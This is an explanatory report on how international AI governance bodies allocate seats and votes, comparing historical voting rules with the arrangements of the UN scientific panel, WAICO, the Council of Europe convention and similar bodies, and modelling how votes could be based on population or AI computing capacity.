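# Voting and representation rules for international AI governance bodies

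## What a body's voting and representation rules decide

An international organisation is a body that states set up by treaty to act together on some subject. Its voting and representation rules determine who takes part in its decisions and how much each member counts. In the General Assembly of the United Nations (UN), every state has one vote. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, a member's votes depend on the size of its economy. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) reports that high-income countries hold 70% of the IMF's votes. The two bodies have nearly the same members, but a coalition of small, poor states that wins easily in the Assembly can lose badly in the Fund, even if every government takes the same position in both.

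Anyone who designs an international body for artificial intelligence (AI) has to choose between these models or combine them. Much of the early writing on such bodies concerned what they should do. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals, sorts them by function, from panels that summarise the science to agencies that enforce restrictions. It lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among the questions still open.

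### Organs and powers

Most international organisations have three main organs. The assembly brings together all the members, sets general policy and usually approves the budget. The council is smaller, meets more often and handles business that cannot wait for the assembly. The secretariat is the permanent staff, who prepare decisions and carry them out but have no vote. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, for example, the assembly is called the General Conference and the council is called the Board of Governors, which has 35 members. A state with an equal vote in the assembly can still have little influence if a council on which it has no seat makes the decisions that matter to it.

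Some organs can only make recommendations, which members may legally ignore, while others can make binding decisions, which create legal duties even for members that voted against them. In the UN, General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, but the Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) connects this difference to the voting rules. Powerful states expected to lose votes in the Assembly, so they made sure that its resolutions would not bind them. In the Security Council, they insisted on a veto for each of the five permanent members, which lets any one of them block a decision. Small states insisted in turn on a high threshold, now nine votes of 15, so that the permanent members would also need support from the others. The resulting rule is very strict, and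 the Council often deadlocks.

### Three families of voting rule

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) sorts voting rules by whether members have equal voting power and how easily one member can block a decision.

Under unanimity, votes are equal and every member has a veto. Consensus is similar, but the UN's legal office describes it as adoption without a vote, possible only when no delegation formally objects, though some may have reservations about the substance. Members can therefore let a decision pass by staying silent, whereas strict unanimity requires each of them to agree. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, a conference draft on 219 organisations, shows that definitions of consensus vary widely. The rules of the Organization of the Black Sea Economic Cooperation define it as the absence of any objection. Under the statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency,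 if the members cannot all agree, a decision still counts as consensus when no more than two of them object.

When a body decides by majority and gives each state one vote, all states have equal votes and none can veto a decision alone. Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024), in *Voting rights in treaties*, found that equal votes were the usual arrangement in the agreements they compared. The required majority may be simple or larger. The World Health Organization (WHO) requires two thirds for important questions, such as adopting a convention, and a simple majority for most others. It counts only members "present and voting", which excludes those that abstain. If a body of 190 states uses this formula, and 100 attend a vote but 40 of them abstain, 31 votes are enough for a simple majority.

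Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, based on a measure such as trade, financial contributions or economic size. It can speed up decisions, because a few large members may have enough votes together to pass them. It can also slow decisions down, because a member with a large enough share of the votes may have a veto that the treaty doesn't mention, as the United States does over the IMF's most important decisions.

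### From unanimity to Bretton Woods

The oldest of these rules is unanimity. Traditional international law treated states as equals and held that nothing could bind a state without its consent, so early diplomatic conferences needed every state's agreement. Forethought, relying here mainly on a 1980 article by the legal scholar Stephen Zamora, traces the first departure from unanimity to nineteenth-century technical unions, which handled practical matters such as post and telegraphs. Unanimity was unworkable for them, their powers were narrow enough for governments to risk losing a vote, and their delegates were often technical experts, who minded being outvoted less than diplomats did.

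After the First World War, majority voting spread, for instance to the International Labour Organization, while the Council of the League of Nations kept unanimity for most issues. Organisations that managed trade in a single commodity began to weight members' votes by their imports and exports. This suited them because their job was narrow and nobody could seriously dispute how much each member traded. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference gave the IMF and the World Bank weighted votes. The UN, founded the next year, instead used equal votes and majority decisions everywhere except the Security Council. When UN agencies wanted extra safeguards, they tended to require larger majorities rather than weight votes, because weighted votes were politically harder to accept.

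Blake and Payton's data cover 266 organisations from 1944 to 2005. By Forethought's rounding, about 45% began with majority voting, 35% with unanimity and 20% with weighted votes. New organisations with weighted votes have become noticeably rarer since the late 1970s.

The choice of voting rule depended heavily on an organisation's size and subject. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, an organisation with five founders, no major power among them, and a subject outside security and economics had about an even chance of adopting unanimity. With 15 founders the chance fell to about a quarter. Above 40 it was close to zero, and the chance of majority voting was over 90%. A security mandate made unanimity 48 percentage points more likely. Weighted voting was 76 points more likely if the organisation was a bank or fund, and eight points more likely if a major power was among the founders.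 Several of these factors would apply to a global AI body, and past practice does not point to a single rule for that combination. A large membership favours majority voting, a security mandate favours unanimity, and dependence on a few rich or technically advanced members favours weighted voting.

Blake and Payton's count also has limits. They recorded only one rule per organisation, the founding rule for ordinary substantive decisions in its highest organ. They also counted consensus as unanimity, and Gould objects that this hides the largest change of recent decades, the shift to consensus. In her data, consensus was the main rule in 27% of the organisations founded between 1945 and 1989 and 60% of those founded between 1990 and 2012. Strict unanimity was the least common rule.

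Formal voting rules matter even in bodies that usually decide by consensus, because members know how a vote would come out and negotiate accordingly. Lockwood Payton (2010) notes that almost all organisations have official voting rules, yet many often proceed by consensus. When the chair of the IMF's Executive Board sums up the "sense of the meeting", the phrase means a position whose supporters have enough votes to carry it. The Inter-American Development Bank, which also decides mostly by consensus, has dropped loan proposals that lacked the votes to pass. The political scientist Richard Steinberg went further in 2002, describing consensus in world trade talks as "invisible weighted voting", in which powerful states get their way behind a show of equality. Gould finds that his own cases only partly support this, since one of the two trade rounds he studied reflected the wishes of developing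 countries rather well.

### Quick decisions against protection from being outvoted

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, argue that any voting threshold involves a tradeoff between decision costs and exploitation costs. Decision costs are the time and concessions needed to assemble enough votes. Exploitation costs are what members lose when others outvote them. A higher threshold raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs.

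In this example, five states vote on three proposals, and each state votes for any proposal that benefits it. The gains and losses are invented and can be in any common unit.

| Proposal | Effect on the five states | Total | Simple majority (3 votes) | Four fifths (4 votes) | Unanimity (5 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | four gain 3 each, one loses 5 | +7 | passes | passes | fails |
| B | three gain 3 each, two lose 1 each | +7 | passes | fails | fails |
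| C | three gain 1 each, two lose 4 each | −5 | passes | fails | fails |

A simple majority rule passes C, although C does more harm than good. A four-fifths rule blocks both B and C. A unanimity rule blocks every proposal, including A, unless the four states that gain from A compensate the one that loses. They gain enough to do this, since their combined gain is 12 and the loser needs only 5. But arranging such payments is expensive, and a state with a veto can hold out for much more than its loss, or demand payment even when it would gain from the proposal.

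No threshold can separate B from C, because both split the states three to two and a vote does not record how much a state cares. Posner and Sykes suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought, so that strong preferences count for more. They concede it may be too new or unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

A right to leave can protect members, as a high threshold does. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, found exit clauses in 41% of the organisations that decide by unanimity, 57% of those with equal votes and majority decisions, and 77% of those with weighted votes. Exit clauses are thus most common where a small member is easiest to outvote. At Bretton Woods, for example, the weaker states feared the IMF's weighted votes and got an exit clause.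 An adviser to the US State Department wrote that their freedom to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the large members.

The same three scholars work out the logic in *Insuring the weak*. Suppose that joining is worth *w* to the weaker members, and that the dominant group can later push through a change that shifts an amount *x* from them to itself, leaving them with *w* − *x*. If they have neither a veto nor an exit, *x* could exceed *w*, so it is safer not to join. With a veto, they can hold *x* at zero. If they can leave freely, they will do so once *w* − *x* falls below zero, so a dominant group that wants to keep them can take at most *w*. Exit therefore protects them less than a veto does, because they may still lose everything they gained by joining, though no more.

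Exit also suits some tasks badly. *Insuring the weak* notes that withdrawals do more damage where an organisation provides a public good, which benefits members and outsiders alike. A body that restrained dangerous AI would presumably provide such a good, since a state that left would escape the restraint while everyone else still bore the risk. Its founders would therefore be less able to offer exit in place of a strong vote.

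Enforcement complicates the trade-off further. Maggi and Morelli's *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* starts from the fact that nobody can force a sovereign state to follow a decision it voted against, so a majority can win a vote and still not get the policy. Unanimity avoids most of this problem, which helps explain why it remains common despite being slow. The model also predicts majority voting mainly among states with similar preferences, which lose less when they are outvoted.

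### Equal states, equal people or influence by contribution

Whether a distribution of votes is fair is a separate question from speed and protection. There are at least three standards of fairness, and they conflict.

Equality of states gives each government an equal vote. This fits the legal principle that states are sovereign equals and gives small countries a reason to join, but it also gives a country of ten thousand people as much say as one of more than a billion. Governments can also disagree about who may cast a state's vote. Schouten and colleagues describe how the European Union (EU) has sought, and in some treaties won, the right to vote on behalf of its members, so that a single delegate may cast as many as 27 votes. In the WHO's negotiations on a pandemic agreement, EU negotiators threatened to walk out over a text that would have limited voting to parties present.

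Under the principle of equality of people, each person counts the same, so a country's votes are proportional to its population. This is the usual democratic standard within a country. Between countries, it would concentrate votes in a few very populous states, and governments would still hold those votes, including some governments that their people did not choose.

Allocating influence by capability or contribution gives more votes to the members that fund the work or whose cooperation it needs. Zamora defended this in 1980 on practical grounds, arguing that economic organisations would find their decisions ignored if their rules ignored the existing distribution of power. But contributions depend on wealth. Druschke and Nievas calculate that, relative to national income, voting power in the IMF costs low-income countries 26 times as much as it costs rich ones. Charging every member the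 same price per vote can look neutral and still favour those who can most easily pay. In *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000), O'Neill and Peleg find the same dispute in many organisations, where rich states demand votes for their money and poor states appeal to sovereign equality.

ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, shows how much members' shares of the vote depend on the standard used to allocate them. Its seven members are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Votes are weighted by contribution, which gives the EU 45.6% and each of the others 9.1%. With equal votes, every member would have about 14%. If votes were weighted by population, China and India together would have roughly 70% and the EU little more than a tenth.

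### The order of the choices

A drafter meets these questions in roughly the following order, and each answer narrows the ones after it.

1. Decide who may join, and whether the body will advise its members or bind them.
2. Choose what votes depend on: statehood, population, money paid in, or some measure of AI capacity.
3. Decide whether small members need a floor, a guaranteed minimum of seats or votes, and whether large ones need a cap, a maximum share.
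4. Write the seat allocation for the council, the rule that decides which members sit there when there is no room for all.
5. Set the decision threshold, the number or share of votes that carries a decision, and work out which members could block one, alone or together.
6. Decide whether any decisions should need separate majorities, for example one of states and another of population.
7. Write the amendment clause, which governs changes to the treaty's own text, and choose which provisions should be harder to change than the rest.
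8. Provide a way for seats and votes to shift as members grow or decline, so that every adjustment does not need a new treaty.

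## How the AI bodies that exist in 2026 share out seats and votes

Governments have created several international bodies for AI since 2024, and their founding texts allocate seats and votes in very different ways. A UN panel of experts, a new organisation in Shanghai and a Council of Europe treaty have the most detailed rules. The other bodies mainly advise, discuss or run tests, and have little to vote on.

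### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes an annual report on AI's capabilities, risks and effects. An advisory body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023 proposed the panel. The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325), without a vote in August 2025.

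The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individual experts and do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends candidates, whom the UN General Assembly then appoints. Under the Assembly's terms, no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff may not serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

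The limit of two members per nationality means that no country's nationals can hold more than 5% of the seats. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, according to the list published by the research institute IISD. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, has one member, as does Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 47,000 inhabitants. No country is guaranteed a member. The members come from 37 countries, so 156 of the UN's 193 member states have no national on the panel.

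The resolution also calls for geographical balance but gives no numbers. The table sorts IISD's list by UN regional group and compares the result with an allocation proportional to the number of states in each group. It counts the United States and Türkiye with the Western group, as the UN does in elections.

| Regional group | Panel members | Share of panel | UN member states | Members if proportional to states |
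|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 54 | 11.2 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 54 | 11.2 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 23 | 4.8 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 33 | 6.8 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 37.5% | 29 | 6.0 |

The Western group has two and a half times as many seats as it would have if seats were allocated by the number of states in each group. Allocating them by population would give it even fewer, since its countries have about 12% of the world's people.

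Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an opinion article by a former IAEA official, makes the stronger complaint that more than two thirds of the members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there. That would be at least 27 of the 40 members. If "North" covers the whole Western group, Eastern Europe, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, IISD's list has 21 northern members, so at least six of the other 19 would need a second nationality from the North. That may be true, but the article names nobody and gives no count, and it wrongly puts the number of countries at 40.

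The same article objects that most members studied in North America or Europe and that most work for northern institutions or multinational technology companies. Nationality figures don't show where members studied or work, and the panel's caps do little to prevent this concentration. The limit on affiliation stops one university or company from filling the panel, but it would allow 40 members from 40 different northern institutions.

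Before the selection, Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue* raised the opposite worry, that the cap could exclude excellent candidates with ties to two countries. The resolution does not specify whether a dual national counts toward one country's limit or both. Counting them toward both makes the cap stricter for people with two passports, while counting them toward only one allows a country to have more than two of its citizens on the panel. A drafter who copies this cap should specify which rule applies.

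### Who chose the 40, and who objected

The method for selecting the Scientific Panel's members changed during the negotiations. Under a May 2025 draft, an independent committee of 20 would have appointed them, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. States would have nominated and elected half of the committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half. The next draft gave states a larger role, which the advocacy group Global Partners Digital criticised as a clear step backwards in *Final Stretch, High Stakes*. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, could not support that draft either. They wanted member states to come first in AI governance and developing countries to get more help.

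The final text dropped the committee. The Secretary-General draws up the list, taking due account of states' nominees, and the states decide whether to appoint the people on it. More than 2,600 people applied, the Inquirer reports, and the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them. The Assembly then received one name for each place.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of its artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against. The United States called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. A US delegate also complained that the selection was not transparent, according to the Inquirer.

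Ukraine supported the panel and objected only to the expert nominated by Russia. It believed this expert had a conflict of interest because of links to Russian institutions, which included managing a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose one person without withholding its support from the other 39, and it abstained. Voting on a complete list protects a carefully balanced selection, because a majority cannot strike out individual experts it dislikes, but it also gives most of the power to whoever writes the list.

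Another 72 member states cast no vote. Envoy's article notes that small island states and smaller African countries were absent especially often, and interprets this as quiet dissatisfaction, but the evidence for that is thin. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote, which suggests that many developing countries would have let the list pass without one. Small missions also miss meetings because they have few staff, and a state that owes two full years of contributions can lose its vote in the Assembly.

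The resolution says little about how the panel itself should decide. Members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. No voting rule covers the annual report. After the appointments, the United Kingdom urged the members to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish their procedures. A single member could delay or weaken a finding if the panel required consensus. With majority rule, the panel would need some way to record dissent, or readers might assume that all members agreed.

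The Assembly set the panel's founding rules by resolution and can change them the same way, with one vote per state. The panel's members have no say in such changes. The Assembly plans to consider widening the panel's mandate when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology, during the session that opens in September 2027.

### WAICO: equal votes and a very low bar for starting

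The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has states as its members. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said it had 38 founding members (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*, 2026).

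SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* gives an earlier list of 37 members: 16 from Asia (including Russia), 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe. The list does not include the United States, Japan, India or any EU country.

The agreement creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, according to the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras's article-by-article description (Magliveras, 2026). The Council decides in plenary sessions, which require a quorum of two thirds of all member states. Members first try to reach consensus. If they fail "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting. Each member has one vote, and none has a permanent seat or a formal veto.

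The agreement thus follows the equality of states. China has roughly two fifths of the members' combined population but one vote in 38, or 2.6%. Members that pay more do not get more votes either. Each member will pay according to its contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries, and the Council may also take development and ability to pay into account.

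Donating money or hosting the headquarters could still bring influence. The Council may accept funds from companies, individuals, governments and international organisations, provided they do not distort WAICO's purposes, and China hosts the headquarters. Because the Council must seek consensus before it votes, a host or large donor has time to persuade other members. Much will depend on who decides that every effort to reach consensus has been exhausted. That decision could be one of the chair's powers, which Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to define.

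The number of votes needed for a decision depends on how many states have ratified the agreement and how many attend. The table shows the figures for three membership sizes, assuming that nobody present abstains.

| Member states | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend | Votes against that block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
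| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras puts the minimum for 29 members at 13 votes, but with 20 states present, 13 votes is 65%, just short of two thirds. Abstentions lower the number of votes needed, as they do in the WHO. If six of the 20 abstain, ten votes from the other 14 are enough, or about a third of the 29 members.

The row for three members matters because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Two states could then hold a valid meeting. If both voted, either could block a decision, and if one abstained, the other could decide alone. Magliveras warns that WAICO would in effect become a bilateral arrangement.

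The first members to ratify could also shape the organisation for later members. The Council adopts the financial regulations, sets the scale of contributions and approves applications for membership, and Magliveras expects it to write its own rules of procedure. A founding member that ratifies two years late could find all of this already decided. A drafter could prevent this by requiring more ratifications at the start, or by making the first rules provisional until a set number of states had joined.

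China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Foreign Ministry's spokesman said that China, as initiator and host, was taking the lead. If China is the first to ratify, ratification by two more states would bring WAICO into existence. Members may leave with at least a year's notice but must still pay what they owe. Neither the Chinese ministry's summary nor Magliveras's account covers how members can amend the agreement, which would be the first thing to check before advising a government to ratify.

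### A treaty whose voting rules do not exist yet

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It is separate from the EU, and it lets countries outside Europe join some of its treaties. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A party is a state, or the EU, that has agreed to be bound by the convention.

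The treaty text reprinted in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) creates a Conference of the Parties in which every party has a representative. Nobody selects members, and the Conference has no minimum or maximum size. It discusses how the treaty is working, makes recommendations on the treaty's interpretation and considers possible amendments. Article 23 requires the Conference to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months of the treaty's entry into force, but does not allocate votes or set a general decision threshold.

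Any party could therefore hold up the rules, and the parties could easily disagree about how many votes the EU should have. In June 2025 the Commission proposed that the EU join. Suppose it joins, its member states don't join separately, and ten other states are parties. If each party has one vote, the EU has one of 11, or 9%. If the EU votes on behalf of all its members, it has 27 of 37, or 73%, enough to win a two-thirds vote alone.

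The World Intellectual Property Organization's recent Design Law Treaty offers a third possibility. Schouten and colleagues describe how, during the talks, the EU asked for automatic proxies for all its members. The other negotiators refused, but allowed the EU to cast a vote for each member state that is itself a party, whether or not that state attends. Under this formula, the EU would have no votes if it joined the AI convention without its members. The Conference needs a rule for this before its first contested vote, and by then the EU may be one of the parties whose consent the rule requires.

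Article 28 sets a separate procedure for amendments. A party, the Conference or the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers can propose one. The Committee, where the 46 member governments sit, must approve it, and it enters into force only after every party has accepted it. A party such as Japan, if it ratified, would have no vote on the Committee but could block an amendment by refusing to accept it.

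The Committee also sets the financial contributions of parties from outside the Council of Europe, jointly with those parties. It can exclude such a party from the Conference's work by ending relations with that country over serious violations of human rights or the rule of law. If the Council of Europe expels a party on such grounds, the Conference decides whether to restrict that party's participation.

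None of these arrangements is in operation. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and Magliveras found that no signatory had ratified it by August 2026. Fewer than half of the eligible states had signed. WAICO has a lower requirement and may therefore start work first, although its agreement is almost two years newer.

### The AI Board, the Global Dialogue and the safety institutes

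The European Artificial Intelligence Board helps the Commission and national authorities apply the EU's AI Act. Each of the 27 member states chooses one representative for a three-year term, renewable once. The Commission's AI Office attends without a vote. Representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, which takes 18 states if each has one vote. Malta therefore has the same weight as Germany on the Board, but less when the EU amends the AI Act. The Board's composition can only be changed by such an amendment, which requires the European Parliament's agreement and normally the support of 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population.

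The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has no fixed membership. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups meet once a year for one or two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The first session took place in July 2026. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs were from Estonia and El Salvador.

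The Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs, not a vote on a final text, so the co-chairs decide which points of agreement and disagreement to record. After the second session, they will also consult governments on a common understanding of priorities. The General Assembly can revise this arrangement and the scientific panel's at the same review.

National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, formed an international network in November 2024 with ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the EU. The network has no treaty, council or weighted votes, and each institute chooses whether to take part in joint tests. This avoids disputes over voting rules, but the network can't require governments to do anything.

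### Where an outvoted member could be bound

The scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and the safety institutes cannot impose duties on any state. The AI Board advises, and the binding obligations in its field come from the AI Act. The Framework Convention will bind its parties through their own ratification, not by majority vote. Its Conference makes recommendations, and no amendment can take effect if a party refuses it.

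WAICO comes closest to binding members by vote. Once it exists, two thirds of those voting can set members' contributions, admit new states and adopt rules, even if the other members object. Magliveras thinks it might also issue legally binding principles and guidelines on AI without a new treaty. If the agreement allows that, 18 votes at a poorly attended meeting could create duties for 38 states. But the functions he lists, such as aligning strategies, sharing good practice and building policy consensus, suggest a weaker role. For now, WAICO's voting rules mostly affect its money, membership and internal rules. No existing AI body can order a state by majority vote to restrict or stop the development of an AI system.

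## Choosing what votes are based on: states, people, money or AI capacity

A hypothetical organisation with six members, A to F, shows how much the basis for allocating votes matters. The members have a total population of 2.5 billion, more than half of it in A. C has 70% of the members' AI computing capacity, which is the combined power of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems.

The table shows each member's share of the votes under four rules. Under the square-root rule, votes are proportional to the square root of population, so a country with four times as many people as another gets twice as many votes. In the AI capacity column, each member's share of the votes equals its share of the group's computing capacity.

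| Member | Population (millions) | Equal votes | By population | By AI capacity | By square root of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | 16.7% | 56.0% | 15% | 35.9% |
| B | 450 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 8% | 20.4% |
| C | 350 | 16.7% | 14.0% | 70% | 18.0% |
| D | 200 | 16.7% | 8.0% | 2% | 13.6% |
| E | 90 | 16.7% | 3.6% | 4% | 9.1% |
| F | 10 | 16.7% | 0.4% | 1% | 3.0% |

Suppose a decision needs a simple majority (more than half of the votes). With equal votes, any four members can pass it. The four smallest, C, D, E and F, can win with only 26% of the people. B, D, E and F could also outvote A and C, which together have 85% of the computing capacity. With votes by population, A decides everything alone, and with votes by AI capacity, C does. Under the square-root rule, no member has a majority alone. A wins if B or C joins it, but A and D together fall just short, at 49.5%.

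### Measuring the gap between votes and people

The Loosemore-Hanby index, which two political scientists published in 1971, measures disproportionality in a single number. It is half the sum of the absolute gaps between each member's share of the votes, *v*, and its share of the population, *p*:

D = ½ × Σ |*v* − *p*|

With equal votes, the gaps for A to F are 39.3, 1.3, 2.7, 8.7, 13.1 and 16.3 percentage points. They add up to about 81.4, and half of that is 40.7, so 40.7% of the votes would have to move between members for votes to match population. The formula halves the sum because each extra vote one member has is a vote another member lacks.

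Two other measures are easier to picture: votes per inhabitant and the smallest population able to win. The first is a country's votes divided by its population, which can be compared across countries. The second is the smallest share of the members' combined population that a group of members can represent and still pass a decision.

| Basis | Disproportionality | Highest against lowest votes per inhabitant | Smallest population able to win |
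|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 40.7 | 140 to 1 (F against A) | 26% (C, D, E, F) |
| Population | 0 | 1 to 1 | 56% (A) |
| AI capacity | 57.0 | 20 to 1 (C against D) | 14% (C) |
| Square root of population | 20.1 | 12 to 1 (F against A) | 36% (B, C, E, F) |

The index compares votes with population, so votes by population score a perfect zero, even though they leave five of the six governments unable to affect any decision. If the index compared votes with AI capacity instead, votes by capacity would score zero and votes by population would score 57.0.

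### Counting states or counting people

Giving every state an equal vote requires no data, so members have no figures to dispute or inflate. Schwartzberg (2004) objects, however, that the vote of a state paying 0.001% of the UN's budget counts as much as China's or the United States'.

This matters most when an AI body's decisions are binding. A and C would not want B, D, E and F to be able to shut down their computing capacity, so they would probably either stay out or insist that the body only give advice, as powerful states did with the UN General Assembly. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, may be a precedent. Forethought tentatively concludes that the Authority's members lost the United States because they would not agree to weighted votes in 1994.

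The best argument for basing votes on population is that AI affects people in countries that don't build it. Population figures are also public, change slowly and are hard to fake by enough to matter. Population weighting would not give one member control of a global body, as it does in the example, because no country has much more than a sixth of the world's people. But most small countries would have almost no votes unless the treaty guaranteed them a minimum number.

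The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 that each country's votes be proportional to the square root of its population, to give citizens of large and small countries equal influence over decisions. More generally, a member's votes can be proportional to its population raised to some power. A power of 0 gives every member equal votes, 0.5 gives Penrose's square roots and 1 gives votes in proportion to population. A drafter can also choose any value in between.

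The IMF similarly narrows differences in economic size. Forethought describes a formula that combines national income, openness, the variability of payments and capital flows, and reserves, then applies a "compression factor" of 0.95, which narrows the differences only slightly. If the example body raised its populations to the power of 0.95, A would still have 54.1% of the votes and sole control. A would lose its majority only if the exponent fell to about 0.84.

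Under square-root voting, as under equal voting, a country can gain votes by splitting up. If A divided into two equal states, they would together have 44.2% of the votes instead of 35.9%. If the EU's 27 countries joined separately, they would together have more than four times as many votes as the EU would as a single member. A treaty that uses square roots therefore must define what counts as one member.

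### Basing votes on money

Basing votes on contributions suits organisations that mainly handle their members' money. It encourages members to pay, and the organisation can check the figures in its own accounts. At the World Bank, votes follow each member's share of the capital. Forethought quotes the criticism that these shares were close to actual contributions when the Bank was founded, but that some large shareholders, especially the United States, now have influence out of proportion to their current costs.

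Basing votes on contributions makes less sense for a body that inspects AI developers or sets rules for them, because running it would be cheap compared with the industry it oversees. If it cost $500 million a year, a member could buy half the votes for $250 million. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite a forecast that training a single prominent model would cost $1 billion by 2027. A government with a large AI industry could easily afford to control the regulator, and its companies would have good reason to help pay.

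A joint project to build AI would be different because its members would have to contribute large sums. Forethought suggests that weighted votes may be acceptable mainly in organisations of that kind, and more among Western allies than worldwide.

### Who has the world's AI computing capacity

Basing votes on AI capacity would give the United States about as much power as C has in the example. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the United States' share of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including chips China makes itself. The United States could therefore pass decisions alone, even those that needed two thirds of the votes.

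The United States is extending its lead in AI computing power. It accounted for 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI data reported in 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the country to have 80% of global computing power by 2028 (IANS, *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*, 2026).

If votes were based on AI capacity, some countries would have none. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a census of public cloud computing that sorts countries into three groups. Countries in the "Compute North" have enough advanced chips to develop AI, those in the "Compute South" can mostly only run it, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no meaningful capacity.

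China's share depends heavily on what is counted. The table compares six measures. The patent figure comes from Okolo and Raji, the chip count from 何, and the electric power figure from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. The other three come from Epoch AI, including the ownership figure, which is from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

| Measure | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|
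| AI patents | 69.7% |
| Number of AI chips | about 18% |
| Performance of known AI chip clusters, May 2025 | 15% |
| AI capacity in gigawatts of electric power | about 11% |
| Computing power acquired since 2022 | about 10% |
| Computing power that Chinese companies own, end of 2025 | just over 5% |

Counting chips overstates China's capacity because China relies more on weaker chips. Counting patents reverses the ranking, since the United States has only 14.2% of them. A treaty that based votes on "AI capacity" without defining the term would leave the most important decision to whoever later defined it.

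### Who would measure capacity, and how members could game it

Governments would also have to agree on who measures AI capacity. Today's figures come largely from a private institute that uses customs records and sales data. When the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on verified systems, it warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) treats national supercomputers, private clusters and cloud services separately, because each provides a different kind of access, and does not present its figures as national totals.

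Smuggling makes the count harder. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so smuggled chips could account for about 2% to 9% of all votes. To claim those votes, China would have to declare chips obtained in breach of US export controls. Customs records are too inconsistent to settle the count. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

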